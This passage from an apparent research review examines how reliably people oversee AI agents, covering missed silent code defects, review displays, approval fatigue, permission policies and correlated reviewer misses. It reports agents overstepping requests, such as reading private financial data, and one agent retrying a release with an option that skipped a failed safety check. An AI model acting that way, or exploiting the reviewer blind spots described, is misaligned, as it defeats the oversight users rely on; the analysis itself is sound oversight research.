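People's reports of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each person with themselves. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time must have gone on repairing the code. On those tasks they also spent a larger share of their time not typing,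 perhaps because they were reading. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three programs had actually performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of silent defects (18 of 35), up from 28% (10 of 36). They were no more likely to check the code than before, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed.

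This is good evidence that people can improve quickly, but everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. One participant also said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion is reasonable in an experiment where a third of the programs have hidden defects, but people tend to miss a larger share of defects when they are rare, so the same lesson might help less at work.

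A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a program that failed its checks. When one correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants were about as likely to fix a silent defect before seeing a visible failure as afterwards. The drop is a reason to run a larger study, but it doesn't show that a single success makes people careless.

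### A clearer account of the agent's work

If overseers don't know where to look, a better display might show them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) investigated this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent they studied uses a web browser and lists its steps as it goes.

In the first, one task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

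The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so part of this gap may come from differences in task difficulty. But the flowchart may also have contributed, because it draws attention to the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

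For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged half the answers with this display and half with a version of the original. With each display, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers. They correctly rejected answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted wrong ones, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

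The study had too few people to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but the rise in confidence is still a warning. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent counted as met, even when the agent was wrong. In Lang and colleagues' terms, a display like this can change what the overseer believes without making that belief more accurate.

### Dozens of requests a day

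Many overseers approve an agent's actions one at a time while working on something else. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private financial data.

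People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these oversteps (96 of 238). Another group first set general rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18 but let through 60% of the oversteps, nearly all by approving the requests themselves.

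Some participants may have been happy for the agent to do a little extra, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. The two designs also differed in several ways, so we can't say why the second group approved more. But the result is evidence against the idea that people will look more carefully if a system interrupts them less often.

People sometimes see so many requests that they stop paying attention, which is usually called *approval fatigue*. Companies that sell agents have published figures that seem to show it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic later gave a figure of 97%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

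We can't tell from a high approval rate how often people make mistakes. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an overseer who refuses 3% of commands could be catching every dangerous one or none of them. We get a better idea from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more other requests.

That looks like fatigue, although the two groups contained different people, and those who had reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

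The best long-term evidence comes from reviewers of open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth.

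Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it got better, which would mean they were doing their job well. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

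For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at the same company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When reviewing the result, many of them skimmed, relied on the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, instead of reading all of it, though one developer insisted on reading every line. They also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

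*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise reports that software workers give up on reviewing because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. It warns companies against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because workers may be approving out of habit.

These shortcuts save time, and some are sensible. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, so they do object when deciding what the agent should do. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a programmer who has carefully reviewed a plan to archive old records may be less alert to a later command that deletes them.

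Refusing a command may not stop the agent either. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to release software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Suppose our programmer refuses each version of a dangerous command 90% of the time. If the agent tries five versions and the programmer judges each one independently, the programmer has a 41% chance of approving at least one.

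Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to calculate how many requests are too many. The paper simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds their capacity. Each further request lowers their chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action. When the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% got through, because the reviewer was less tired.

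This is a simulation, not an experiment on people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the conclusion follows from that assumption. The three reviewers who judged which actions were risky were AI personas. The simulated overseer is perfect at the start of the day, while Anthropic's testers were far from perfect. The simulation is useful for showing that extra requests can do harm, but companies shouldn't use its numbers to set a limit.

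A loss of skill may be harder to reverse than fatigue, which wears off after a rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand their work to agents gradually lose the abilities they need to oversee them. This is an old worry about automation, and most of the evidence they cite comes from uses of AI other than agents. If they are right, the advantage that skilled programmers had in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues could shrink as more of them stop writing code.

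### What a mistake cost

Nobody in the experiments so far could cause a disaster, which matters a great deal for the logit rule.

| Study | Mistakes that people let through | What happened as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 61% of silent defects | They handed in faulty practice code |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 46% of wrong answers | They gave a wrong verdict in a study |
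| Yan, approving every action | 40% of oversteps | The agent overstepped in a simulation |
| Anthropic | 86% of dangerous commands | Nothing, because the command never ran |

People might well do better if their mistakes had real consequences. One participant in the programming study said that "these tasks felt low stakes" and that they would check more if a task were serious. Interviewees in the same project said similar things about their own work. But these were predictions about effort, and extra effort doesn't always make people more accurate.

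None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the decision the same, so we can't use them to tell how error rates change as the stakes rise. If we fit the logit rule to Yan's 40% and treat all the oversteps as equally harmful, βd is about 0.4. The rule then predicts that if the oversteps did 25 times as much harm, people would allow only about one in 18,000. We can't test that prediction with Yan's data.

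Anthropic also has some evidence from real work that people sometimes approve actions that do real damage. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% in sessions where an automated reviewer made the decisions.

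However, these percentages aren't error rates, because we don't know how many dangerous actions the users refused. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of session, so they may have been doing different work. Anthropic was also promoting the automated reviewer. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Researchers can't let people make grave, irreversible mistakes just to study how they behave when the stakes are that high. But they could randomly vary how much harm participants believe a mistake would cause, while secretly making sure that nothing dangerous runs. That would at least measure how much people's accuracy depends on the harm they expect.

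### Would a second reviewer help?

A company that can't make one overseer reliable might add another. If two people each miss 5% of dangerous commands, and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss the same command only 0.25% of the time. If their mistakes are correlated, the chance that both miss it is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the share that each person misses and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same commands.

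| Correlation | Dangerous commands that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
| 0.15 | 1.0% (1 in 104) |
| 0.5 | 2.6% (1 in 38) |
| 1 | 5% (1 in 20) |

The programming study gives a rough idea of the correlation. The six silent defects varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes in the same room. This suggests that people share blind spots, since otherwise we would expect the success rates to be more alike.

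The participants worked alone, but we can pair up those who reviewed work with the same defect and see how often both missed it. On average, both missed it 39% of the time, compared with 37% if their misses had been unrelated. That implies a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on how we allow for the small number of tasks. So this study doesn't support a correlation as high as 0.5, though if two colleagues had the same training and saw the same misleading label, their misses could easily be more correlated than these strangers' were.

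Even a small correlation matters when there are many reviewers. If each person missed 61% of all defects, as in the study, and did so independently of the others, ten people would all miss the same defect only 0.7% of the time. With the study's success rates for each defect, this would happen about 8% of the time. Nearly all of those failures would involve the defect in the timetable program, which ten people would all miss about 42% of the time. Twelve people per defect is too few to trust the exact numbers, but we should expect this pattern when some mistakes are much harder to see than others, because each new reviewer mostly catches mistakes that an earlier one would have caught.

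A machine won't necessarily catch the mistakes that people miss. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That confidence is reasonable only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers, so we can check how well a person and a machine complement each other. The reviewer missed 116. The testers caught only six of these (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the reviewer caught. If either the reviewer or the testers could have vetoed a command, 110 would still have gone through, although a more attentive overseer might have caught more of them.
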